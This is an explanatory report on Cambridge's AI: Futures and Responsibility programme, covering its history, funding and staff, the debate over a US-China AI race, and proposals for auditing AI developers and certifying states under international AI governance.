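# The AI: Futures and Responsibility programme and AI governance research at Cambridge

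## What the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme is

AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR) is a research programme at the University of Cambridge. It studies the long-term effects of artificial intelligence and what governments and companies should do about them. Two Cambridge centres run it. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) brings philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists together to study AI, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The programme's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped set up both centres. Its stated aim is to "shape the long-term impacts of AI" safely and for humanity's benefit. Its researchers write papers, draft policies and try to get those policies adopted.

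### Origins

CSER came first. Ó hÉigeartaigh set it up with its founders between 2013 and 2015, led its main research projects until 2020, and was acting director from 2021 to 2023, according to *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. His doctorate is in genome evolution, and his biography at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence says he managed a programme on the impacts of future technology at Oxford from 2011 to 2014.

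CFI grew out of CSER. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, granted Cambridge £10 million (then about $15 million) over ten years for a new centre on AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) explained in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that CSER had developed the proposal, but the new centre would be independent and have a broader remit. CSER's work on AI focused on catastrophe and machines more intelligent than people. CFI would keep long-term safety at its core and add nearer-term problems, such as weapons that choose their own targets. The philosopher Huw Price and the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani led it from Cambridge, with partner groups at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The grant created about ten postdoctoral posts across the four universities.

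The length of the grant mattered as much as its size, because research on risks from advanced AI was a small field with little secure money. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that a decade of funding would let good researchers expect lasting careers in it. As a joint programme, AI:FAR combines CSER's concern with extreme outcomes and CFI's interest in how AI is already changing institutions.

In November 2023 the university placed both centres, along with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity under the philosopher Stephen Cave. The university's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* (2023) described this as bringing them "under one banner". The grouping is looser than a merger. At its launch the institute called itself an umbrella under which the centres would continue their own work, and in 2026 it still presents itself as the home of three research centres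 that share a location.

### Money and people

Price, writing as CFI's director in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, dated the centre's launch to October 2016 and described the Leverhulme grant as its core funding. If the grant's ten years ran from the launch, they ended in October 2026. There is little evidence of whether this has changed AI:FAR. In September 2025 CFI still described itself as funded by the Trust and did not mention what would come next, and the Institute's description of its centres in 2026 records no change to CFI. CFI seems likely to have continued past the grant's nominal term, but it is unclear how it is funded and how many people work on AI:FAR.

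There are few public figures for AI:FAR's own income, and the clearest comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises panels of evaluators to advise wealthy donors. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommendation of $280,000 in general support for AI:FAR, payable to the university, with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and CSER, as the donor. A three-person panel with a brief for fairness recommended $233,000 of this. The other $47,000 came from a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's judgements, and the six people on the main panel recommended nothing. AI:FAR does not appear in the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), though that list omits some of the year's recommendations. Ó hÉigeartaigh was an evaluator in 2025.

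Part of the programme's income came from a co-founder of one of its host centres, so for that part it did not have to persuade a donor who doubted that AI could be catastrophic. The source of this money is not evidence for or against the quality of the research.

CSER has also relied on short-term funding. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* records that a $1 million grant from the institute, an American organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, helped CSER create a five-year post for a director. The historian Matthew Connelly took the post in July 2023 and soon left to become a vice dean at Columbia University. CSER then advertised for a successor on a one-year contract from January 2025. Its advertisement, *Director (Fixed term)*, explained that the year would give the centre time to make the case for a permanent job. The centre has kept growing, however, with the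 University of Cambridge recruiting an assistant professor to start there by September 2026.

As of September 2025, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI: Futures and responsibility* listed Ó hÉigeartaigh as the programme's director, with John Burden and the philosopher Henry Shevlin as co-directors. Burden, also a senior research fellow, works on how to measure the capabilities and safety of AI systems. Haydn Belfield was listed as a research fellow. He has also held a post at CSER, and the Future of Life Institute funded him to study an international AI agency and a "CERN for AI", a shared laboratory modelled on the European particle-physics centre. Matthijs Maas, an associate fellow, writes on law and on past cases in which states held back from a technology they could have built.

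Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin also played a large part in the earlier work. Whittlestone was a senior research fellow at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) from 2018 to 2021. Avin, a researcher at CSER, co-wrote many of the programme's best-known reports. CFI lists him among its safety researchers, but he is not on the 2025 staff list.

People who leave a university group can take its ideas with them, and in AI policy they usually go to governments, think tanks or AI companies. Ideas also reach these places through jointly written papers. For example, Whittlestone and Avin co-wrote *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), a paper on testing AI models for dangerous abilities, with lead author Toby Shevlane, who worked at Google DeepMind. Whittlestone's Cambridge post had ended two years earlier. The publication list of the Centre for the Study of Existential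 Risk includes many such collaborations, some with dozens of authors, which makes it hard to say how much of a given idea came from Cambridge.

### Method and strands

AI:FAR divides its work into three steps. Researchers first try to understand which developments in AI might have extreme or very long-lasting effects on society. They then develop interventions that could make those effects better or less dangerous. Finally, they work with governments, companies and civil society to put the resulting policies into practice.

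The middle step requires the most judgement. AI:FAR looks for interventions that are "likely to be robustly beneficial across a range of potential futures", rather than planning for the future that seems most probable. Suppose a government is choosing between a duty on companies to report serious accidents and a crash programme that helps only if AI overtakes human experts within three years. The reporting duty passes the test because it is of some use whether progress is fast or slow. The crash programme might do far more good in one future, but it fails because it would be wasted in the rest. The test suits people who distrust forecasts, including their own. Its weakness is that it can favour modest measures even when the worst future most needs a drastic response, so a critic who thinks that future is near will find the method too cautious.

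CFI sorts the research into four strands, while the programme's own website lists three themes. The difference may only be in how the work is categorised, since AI:FAR shares the strand on global politics with another CFI programme, on narratives and justice.

Researchers in the first strand, futures and foresight, study where AI is heading and how to tell. In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Zoe Cremer and Whittlestone looked for milestones in AI research that, once reached, would indicate that much larger advances might follow. The title refers to the canaries miners once took underground because the birds succumbed to gas before people did. The paper won the prize for best paper at a European workshop on measuring AI progress, according to AI:FAR's *Research themes*. Such milestones make forecasting useful even to a regulator who distrusts predicted dates, because a government can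 decide in advance what to do when one is reached. Researchers in this strand also run role-playing exercises, which Avin and others have written about, to explore how technology companies, governments and civil society might affect one another as AI advances.

The second strand is governance, ethics and responsible innovation. One example is *Toward Trustworthy AI* (2020), a report whose 59 authors include Avin, Belfield and Ó hÉigeartaigh. By then many AI companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to check whether a company kept to them. The report therefore set out technical and institutional mechanisms that would let developers make verifiable claims about their own conduct.

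The best-known output of the safety, security and risk strand is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, and four of them, Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Belfield and SJ Beard, were at Cambridge. The paper examines how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm, and it sorts the threats into digital security (such as automated hacking), physical security (such as drone attacks) and political security (such as surveillance and targeted propaganda). It argues that many attacks had been rare because they took skilled labour, and that AI could do this work at a lower cost. For example, a person used to need time to research and write a convincing fraudulent message to one victim, but with software an attacker can write to thousands. The paper also urges AI researchers to treat misuse as part of their own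 responsibility and to borrow practices from computer security, where people deliberately look for flaws and have settled ways to disclose them.

The report also shows the programme's third step in operation. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Belfield and Avin drew on it in 2019 when they advised the European Commission's expert group on AI. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it while at the AI company OpenAI, later co-founded Anthropic, now one of the leading AI developers. Some of the people who would decide what AI companies do had therefore already put their names to the report's argument, though none of this proves that the report changed what any company did.

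The fourth strand, the global politics of AI, examines how AI affects relations between states. Belfield and Kerry McInerney co-chair it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists Belfield and Christian Ruhl's *Why Policy Makers Should Beware Claims of New "Arms Races"* among the programme's noteworthy papers.

### From narrow systems to frontier AI

The programme used to cover a wider range of topics than it does now. In 2020 its researchers wrote about AI in the response to Covid-19, and they have also studied AI in defence and global agriculture. AI:FAR now describes its work as "heavily focused" on powerful general-purpose systems and the organisations that develop them.

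A general-purpose system differs from what the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk calls a narrow system, which does a single well-specified job and needs a substantial redesign to take on another. AlphaGo Zero, for example, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself, but could do nothing else. At the other extreme, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. People disagree about the exact threshold for AGI, so two forecasts of it may refer to different things.

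Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model can lose this status without changing, because a better one comes out. This is awkward for lawmakers, who need a rule that still covers the right models a year later.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and by extension the chips that supply it. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so compute has drawn interest from people who want to regulate AI. Chips are physical objects that someone has to make, sell and house, whereas anyone with a copy of a model's software can copy it again.

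The expected timescale for AI's effects changed along with the subject. An older description of the safety strand at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) put many of AI's most transformative effects "decades in the future", and CFI's summary of the foresight strand cited voice recognition and machine translation as signs of rapid progress. The researchers have since rewritten that summary, and AI:FAR's *Futures and foresight* now cites models that act with some autonomy on longer tasks and can help with AI research. If AI speeds up the building of better AI, there may be much less time to negotiate treaties or pass laws than the older description implied.

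That shortage of time intensifies three disputes in which the programme's researchers and their Cambridge colleagues have taken sides. They have written under their own names, often with co-authors outside Cambridge, and not on behalf of the university.

The first dispute is over whether China and the Western countries should cooperate on AI or are in a race that one of them is bound to win. Ó hÉigeartaigh has a practical as well as a scholarly interest in the answer, because he runs joint projects with research leaders in China. The second dispute is over enforcement. Companies make promises about safety and states pass laws, but it is far from clear who can hold a developer to its promises, or a state to its duty to regulate, when both gain from moving quickly. The third is over whether control of compute would give governments control of AI, which depends on whether dangerous systems will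 continue to need so many chips. Belfield and Avin helped to write a long paper on this in 2024.

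## Whether China and the West should cooperate on AI or race

Cambridge researchers were arguing against an AI race by 2018, when Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh published *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. The paper considers the harm that could come from an actual race and from the narrative that the US and China are in one. Competitors in a race have a reason to cut corners on safety, and their rivalry may turn into conflict. The narrative can do harm even if nobody is racing, because a government that believes it is behind will be slow to regulate its own companies, and a rival that hears the narrative may start racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the narrative had some basis, since companies were already competing for scarce researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. They looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration.

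Critics of the race narrative need to show both that China is not racing and that talk of a race makes one more likely. Such talk could be harmful even if China turned out to be racing.

### Misunderstanding and disagreement

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) argued that misunderstanding, compared with differences in values, hinders cooperation between East Asia and the West more than people suppose. Two of the five authors, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu, worked in Beijing.

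Their best example is the translation of the Chinese government's 2017 plan for AI. One English version said that China should become "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030, while some others said "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, then told an audience that China meant to dominate the AI industries by 2030. Western writers also described China's social credit system as a single score for all 1.4 billion citizens, when it was a patchwork of separate schemes, many of them aimed at fraud and local corruption. Chinese scholars told the authors that people in China also misunderstand the West, often taking the US for the whole of it and so missing Europe's stricter privacy laws.

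These cases show that misunderstandings exist, but not how much of the mistrust comes from them. Whichever translation is right, a country that wants to be one of the world's main centres for AI is still a competitor, and the authors acknowledge that the change of wording was small.

The paper also argues that people can agree about what to do even when their disagreement about principles is real. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement. One government might want companies to report AI accidents because it cares about individual rights, and another because it cares about public order, and both could sign the same rule. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong had objected that such norms may be too thin to mean much. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied that a norm with several independent justifications should be sturdier than a norm with one. That seems right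 as long as the parties mean the same thing by the norm. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 call for respect for privacy, as Western documents do, but two governments that both endorse privacy may rank it differently when it conflicts with security.

States also do not need to agree about everything. The authors thought standards for AI in healthcare could reasonably vary from place to place, but that military uses, and systems built in one region and used in another, needed international agreement.

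They made four recommendations:

- Researchers should set up joint projects, including work on how to share findings about AI safety.
- They should translate important papers and policy documents.
- Major conferences should alternate between continents.
- Universities should create exchanges for doctoral students and early-career researchers.

All of this costs little, and academics could do most of it without government approval, but it doesn't change the incentives of powerful states. The authors acknowledged this and asked for more research on power and political tension. In the meantime they relied on precedent, citing the experts who helped the Cold War powers towards arms control and the scientists who helped coordinate protection of the ozone layer. They also cited Google's decision not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage, after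 more than 4,000 employees protested. That example is weaker because it involved staff putting pressure on their own employer rather than scholars persuading a foreign government.

### What the academic dialogue has produced

The paper grew out of a workshop in July 2019 that brought researchers from Cambridge and Bath together with scholars from Chinese and Japanese institutions. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. Several attendees reported that organisers of other meetings on Chinese AI had left Chinese participants out.

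Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng have since co-chaired workshops for Chinese and British researchers, and the dialogue included a workshop in China in April 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh has also had a part in the governance programme of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. People usually compare this kind of dialogue to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. It is a demanding comparison, because some of the Pugwash scientists had worked on the weapons and had access to people in power, and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

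The traceable outcomes of the Cambridge dialogue are academic, namely the 2020 paper and a network of researchers who know one another. No public evidence links a decision by either government to these workshops. Private talks might have influence that outsiders cannot see, which makes their effect uncertain but does not justify crediting them with one.

### The "dangerous fiction"

By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was attacking a narrower idea in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that China is racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in order to dominate the world. The prize in such a race is known as a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2014 for a lead big enough to permit "complete world domination", according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of China racing for this advantage "is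 almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

He argues that it is a fiction that the two countries are running towards the same finishing line, though he does not deny that they compete. Two legal scholars, writing in Lawfare, doubt that there is a finishing line at all, because military AI is an accumulation of capabilities with no fixed end. They add that knowledge about AI leaks so quickly that a country which races ahead often speeds up its rivals.

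*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, looks to the technology industry's lobbying to explain why, if the story of an AI race with China is false, it is so popular in Washington. Liu previewed the study the next month in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. By this account, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided that it was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, and its requests for help in beating China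 included looser copyright rules for training data.

Companies have also used the same premise to support opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls, which require a licence to sell advanced chips abroad, so that China would fall behind. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips so that the world would run on American technology. Each said its approach was how America would win. A premise that flexible deserves suspicion, but an argument can be profitable to the person making it and still be true, and Transformer acknowledges that some of the story's advocates sincerely believe it. The study is also connected to interested parties. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is one of the foundations that Liu describes as shaping the Biden administration's thinking.

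A separate Cambridge group, the AI and Geopolitics Project, published an anthology against the race framing in June 2026. Its contributors include the historian of war Lawrence Freedman, the economist Diane Coyle and Kono Taro, a former foreign minister of Japan, according to the Bennett School (2026), the public policy school that announced it. They worry less about whether the framing is accurate than about whether it will come true. They think it narrows the choices politicians believe they have, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. This worry dates from 2018, but a wider range of people now share it. However, the editors assembled the book to challenge the framing, so the contributors' agreement adds little evidence.

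### The case for getting there first

The most influential argument on the other side comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that an "entente" of democracies scale up AI quickly, secure its supply of chips and keep them from its rivals. The coalition would then use AI to gain military superiority and put pressure on its rivals, while offering a share in AI's benefits to a widening circle of countries that supported it, until even its adversaries were better off giving up the contest. Amodei fears that if an authoritarian state gets powerful AI first, it could entrench repression at home and impose terms abroad. Altman has also said that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

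Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case more starkly the same year in *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to start speeding up its own development, so that a lead of months could become overwhelming. He also addressed people who care most about safety, arguing that a country far ahead could slow down at the dangerous moment and use part of its lead to make its systems safe, whereas a country level with a rival could not. The leading country could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

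Aschenbrenner's essay also contains probably the best reply to the "dangerous fiction" argument. His case did not depend on China already racing, because he expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI and then move fast. If he is right, evidence that China was relaxed about AGI last year offers little reassurance, and a government that waits for proof of a Chinese crash programme will get it too late. Some analysts with no commercial interest in the matter share his view of the stakes. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, for example, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the US and China, though not for anyone else.

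Rendall and colleagues raise several objections to Aschenbrenner's plan. China might start a war before it let the US pull ahead. An American monopoly could empower a dictator in America. The plan also assumes that the leader will use its lead to work on safety, and this assumption has held up worst. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A government that puts preserving its lead first will keep putting off using that lead for safety.

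A more modest objection is that dialogue itself has drawbacks. Chinese researchers may pick up know-how from their Western colleagues, and joint events may lend legitimacy to a government that uses AI for surveillance and censorship. When Senator Bernie Sanders shared a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, Transformer reported. The accusation is a weak argument, but the concern behind it is reasonable. A scientist who advises on policy in China may have little freedom to contradict the state, and a Western audience can find it hard to tell a personal view from an official one. Participants therefore have reason to be careful about what they share and sign, though this concern is weaker for a closed workshop than for a joint declaration.

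### Is China's government trying to build AGI?

In a 2025 article for The Wire China, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. They said the leadership wanted AI to raise productivity and help move the economy away from low-cost exports, and they saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

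Official plans are mostly consistent with this view. The AI+ Initiative, China's main national blueprint for AI, is about spreading applications through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions general AI only to say that China will "explore development paths" towards it. Liu adds in Transformer that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would need.

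Company behaviour is harder to interpret. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Liu points out that Zhipu, a start-up, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI is the best-funded company of its kind and the figures leave out what a giant like Alibaba can spend from its own funds. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on scale would make no sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, some of China's restraint comes from limited means rather than preference, and it might not last if Chinese firms could get more chips.

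The newest evidence is ambiguous. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to call the technology "super intelligence", according to the White House statement reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and they discussed the subject again in November. The idea has therefore reached the top of the Chinese state, and the 2025 account of sceptical advisers may already be dated. But discussing superintelligence with a rival doesn't show that China is racing to build it, and Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still found that China was not obviously behaving in public as though it wanted to build it first. The evidence is fairly good that China had no state-led crash programme up to early 2026, but it is a much weaker guide to what China will do next, which is what Aschenbrenner's argument depends on.

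### Mistrust or a real conflict of interest?

Suppose that each government can either race or hold back. Each may most want both to hold back, and race only because it fears that the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The obstacle is then mistrust, and translations, workshops and inspections could help a lot. But each may instead most want to race while the other holds back, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Better understanding will not help in that case, because each side already understands the other, and an agreement needs some way to catch and punish cheating.

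The game the two countries are in depends partly on what they believe about AI. Racing alone looks very attractive if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, but both sides should prefer restraint if nobody can control a superintelligence, because the winner then loses along with everyone else. Rendall and colleagues take the danger of losing control as a reason to cooperate, but they also quote a warning from Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept even a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. Liu describes both Schmidt and Wang as promoters of the race narrative, so at least some of its promoters recognise that it could lead officials to take such a risk.

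In spring 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. By November he was preparing a dialogue with China. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reported that the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that Bessent expected them to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

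This is more than most advocates of cooperation could have hoped for a year earlier, but it has limits. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The US had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting, and the leaders left that dispute unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

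Both explanations seem partly right. The governments have agreed on matters where neither gains from the other's mistake, such as mistaking an accident for an attack. They have not agreed on chips or the pace of development, where one side's gain may be the other's loss. The 2020 paper was right that states can agree on practice without agreeing on principles. But better translation would not end the dispute over chips, because China wants chips that the US does not want it to have.

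### Can rivals share safety research?

Sharing safety research looks like the easiest kind of cooperation, because nobody wants a rival to lose control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cold War, when the US gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links. These locks prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon without making it more powerful.

Some AI safety research also makes AI systems more useful. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably does so whatever the instructions are. The fear that dialogue leaks know-how therefore has some basis, and whether China and the West should cooperate has to depend on the kind of research.

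*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and many colleagues, only one of them at Cambridge, considers whether cooperation in each area might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It identifies two areas as suitable for cooperation. These are verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement without seeing its secrets, and shared protocols, such as common procedures for handling a dangerous model. Verification is useful even if the two countries really are in a prisoner's dilemma and have no intention of trusting each other.

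The exchange that Bessent described is a harder case. Two governments can compare how they organise tests, who carries them out and what result should delay a release without revealing much. Sharing the tests themselves would reveal more, because a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon has to contain some of the knowledge it tests for, and a rival could learn from the results what the model can do.

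## How developers and states should be held to safety rules

Two governments that agree to test their AI models before release each need a way to know that the other has done so, and the public needs a way to know the same about companies. For years, the programme's researchers have largely agreed that outsiders must be able to check whether developers keep their promises, and that national rules need an international layer so that states do not undercut one another. They agree much less about what that layer should look like.

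### Checking a company's promises

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) updated the proposals of *Toward Trustworthy AI* and condensed them into seven mechanisms. Two of its twelve authors worked at OpenAI.

Four of the mechanisms change how the company itself works:

- A red team attacks a system as a criminal might, to find its weaknesses first. Outsiders can learn from this whether the developer looked for ways to misuse the system, but only if the team is independent or publishes its results.
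- An audit trail records how the developer built the system, including where the training data came from and what any risk assessment concluded. An auditor can compare this record with what the company says it did.
- Interpretability research tries to explain why a model gave a particular answer. A regulator could use it to check why a model's predictions differ between two groups of people, provided that the explanation reflects what the model really does. Avin and colleagues warn that developers could offer misleading ones.
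- Privacy-preserving machine learning includes ways to train a model without the raw data leaving people's own devices. Many of the tools are open source, so experts can inspect how they treat the data instead of relying on the company's word.

The other three involve outsiders. In a third-party audit, an independent auditor examines confidential material and reports whether the company's claims are true, without publishing the material. A bounty tests the released system itself by paying anyone who finds a flaw in it, as Twitter did in 2021 for biases in its image-cropping algorithm. Shared incident reports let outsiders see how systems fail in use. No company wants to be the first to report, because its reputation would suffer while its competitors stayed silent. Avin and colleagues therefore suggested that companies report anonymously to a trusted third party until regulators make reporting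 compulsory.

As the paper acknowledges, an audit has little value if nothing happens to a company that fails it. The hope was that better information would influence customers, employees and investors as well as regulators. Five years later, *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that the market still offers no way to tell responsible AI from an imitation of it, and so does not reward it. If that is right, the consequences will have to come mainly from law, and most laws apply only within the jurisdiction that passes them.

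### Certifying states instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to extend such laws across borders. Ó hÉigeartaigh was the only one of the twelve authors based at Cambridge, and two others worked at Microsoft. The proposal excludes AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services, where the authors expected slower progress.

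States would set up an International AI Organization, which would develop minimum standards with national regulators. The organization would then certify countries rather than companies or models. To be certified, a country would have to write the standards into its law and show that it could enforce them.

The paper sketches one possible standard, under which a country would have to license the largest models, the firms that train them and the data centres they use, and pass laws making developers liable for harm. Developers would submit their plans before building a model, and either they or a third party would assess the risks. The country's own regulator would deal with developers, so foreign officials would not need to see company secrets.

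Certified states would enforce the rules through trade. They would refuse to import products with AI from an uncertified state anywhere in their supply chain, and they could also refuse to export advanced chips to that state. To be certified, a state might have to write these bans into its own law. Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes political effort, so each government is tempted to leave it to the others. Bans already in law would apply automatically, so a government would have to make an effort to stop them.

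The model comes from three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee aviation, and the US can ban airlines from countries whose oversight is inadequate. The International Maritime Organization does similar work for shipping. The Financial Action Task Force assesses whether laws against money laundering work in practice, and puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list.

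Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Between 2012 and 2022, the share of countries complying with the task force's recommendations on money laundering rose from 36% to 76%. These figures are good evidence that states will accept this kind of scrutiny, but weaker evidence that it works. Aircraft became safer for many reasons, and Trager and colleagues concede that trends in money laundering are hard to assess. Certificates can also become merely symbolic, one of two common failures that *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) warns against.

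In a hypothetical case, a small, rich country refuses to join the scheme and offers AI developers cheap electricity and no licensing requirements. A start-up moves there and trains a model, which a German company wants to build into hospital software. If Germany and its main trading partners are all certified, the company cannot sell that software in any of them, so it buys a model from somewhere else. If the certified states also withhold chips, the start-up cannot replace its hardware as it ages. The country can end these restrictions by passing a licensing law and asking for an audit. If it has too few inspectors, the new organisation would monitor firms on its behalf.

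The pressure has limits. Anyone can copy a model over the internet without going through customs, and an importer may not know which AI went into a product. The country could also trade with other states that stayed out.

The difficulty is bigger if the US is the state that refuses. Certified states would then cut themselves off from many of the best models, and their own companies would demand an exemption. Trager and colleagues recognise that the stricter version of the agreement could weaken or end if a few key markets left. Their scheme could stop small states from becoming havens for unregulated AI, but it has little influence over the US, where most of the leading developers are.

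### A UN body or an American-led alliance

An earlier proposal relied on the UN. In 2019 a group of Cambridge and Oxford researchers, including Belfield, Maas, Cremer and Ó hÉigeartaigh, sent advice to a UN panel (Kemp, Cihon and colleagues, in *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*). They suggested a coordinator for the scattered international law on AI, an intergovernmental panel to assess AI every three years, and a UN organisation to do AI research in the public interest. Groups other than states could have votes, as they do at the International Labour Organization. The proposal included no inspections and no penalty for a state that ignored the regime.

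A UN regime offers every country a place. The Strategist's *Unlocking AI's potential for all through global collaboration* reports that only seven countries had taken part in all of a sample of major AI governance efforts outside the UN, and 118 had taken part in none. Critics object that a UN regime would be bureaucratic. *UN Attempts AI Power Grab*, published by CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, attacked later UN plans for a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a fund and an office to manage them.

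Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put far more weight on the US and its allies. He wrote the paper in September 2024 and explored four institutions:

- National regulators would require developers to give notice before training a frontier model. In time, developers might need approval both to train a model and to release it.
- An international agency would set standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. It would follow the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and might eventually send inspectors into data centres.
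- A treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would keep advanced chips from states that did not meet the agency's standards.
- The US, its allies and the leading Western companies would build frontier models together. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, which he notes is notorious for delays and overspending. The allies would have a voice, but Washington would probably make the decisions.

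In the two later plans, Trager and colleagues would have an international body judge countries, while Belfield would have one monitor companies and their data centres, though he regarded the difference as one of degree. They disagree more about China. Belfield thought the agency would probably have to start without China, and he called a joint US-Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable". His alliance is supposed to have a clear lead over any rival, giving it time to work on safety.

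That is close to Aschenbrenner's argument for racing and has the same weakness, because nothing obliges the leader to use its lead for safety. Belfield replies that allies could object or leave, and that a coalition would find it harder than a single government to plan a surprise attack in secret. This helps only if the US needs its allies enough to listen to them. Belfield's position is also hard to reconcile with Ó hÉigeartaigh's work with Chinese researchers and his attacks on the race narrative. AI:FAR has no single position on this, and Belfield himself had signed the 2019 proposal for a UN regime.

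### Objections to licensing

Voluntary commitments have the advantage of speed. A company can rewrite its testing policy in a week, whereas a law can take years and may be out of date when it passes. Even the numbers in these proposals went out of date quickly. Trager and colleagues suggested, as an example, licensing models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and a year later Belfield described a threshold a hundred times higher as the emerging standard.

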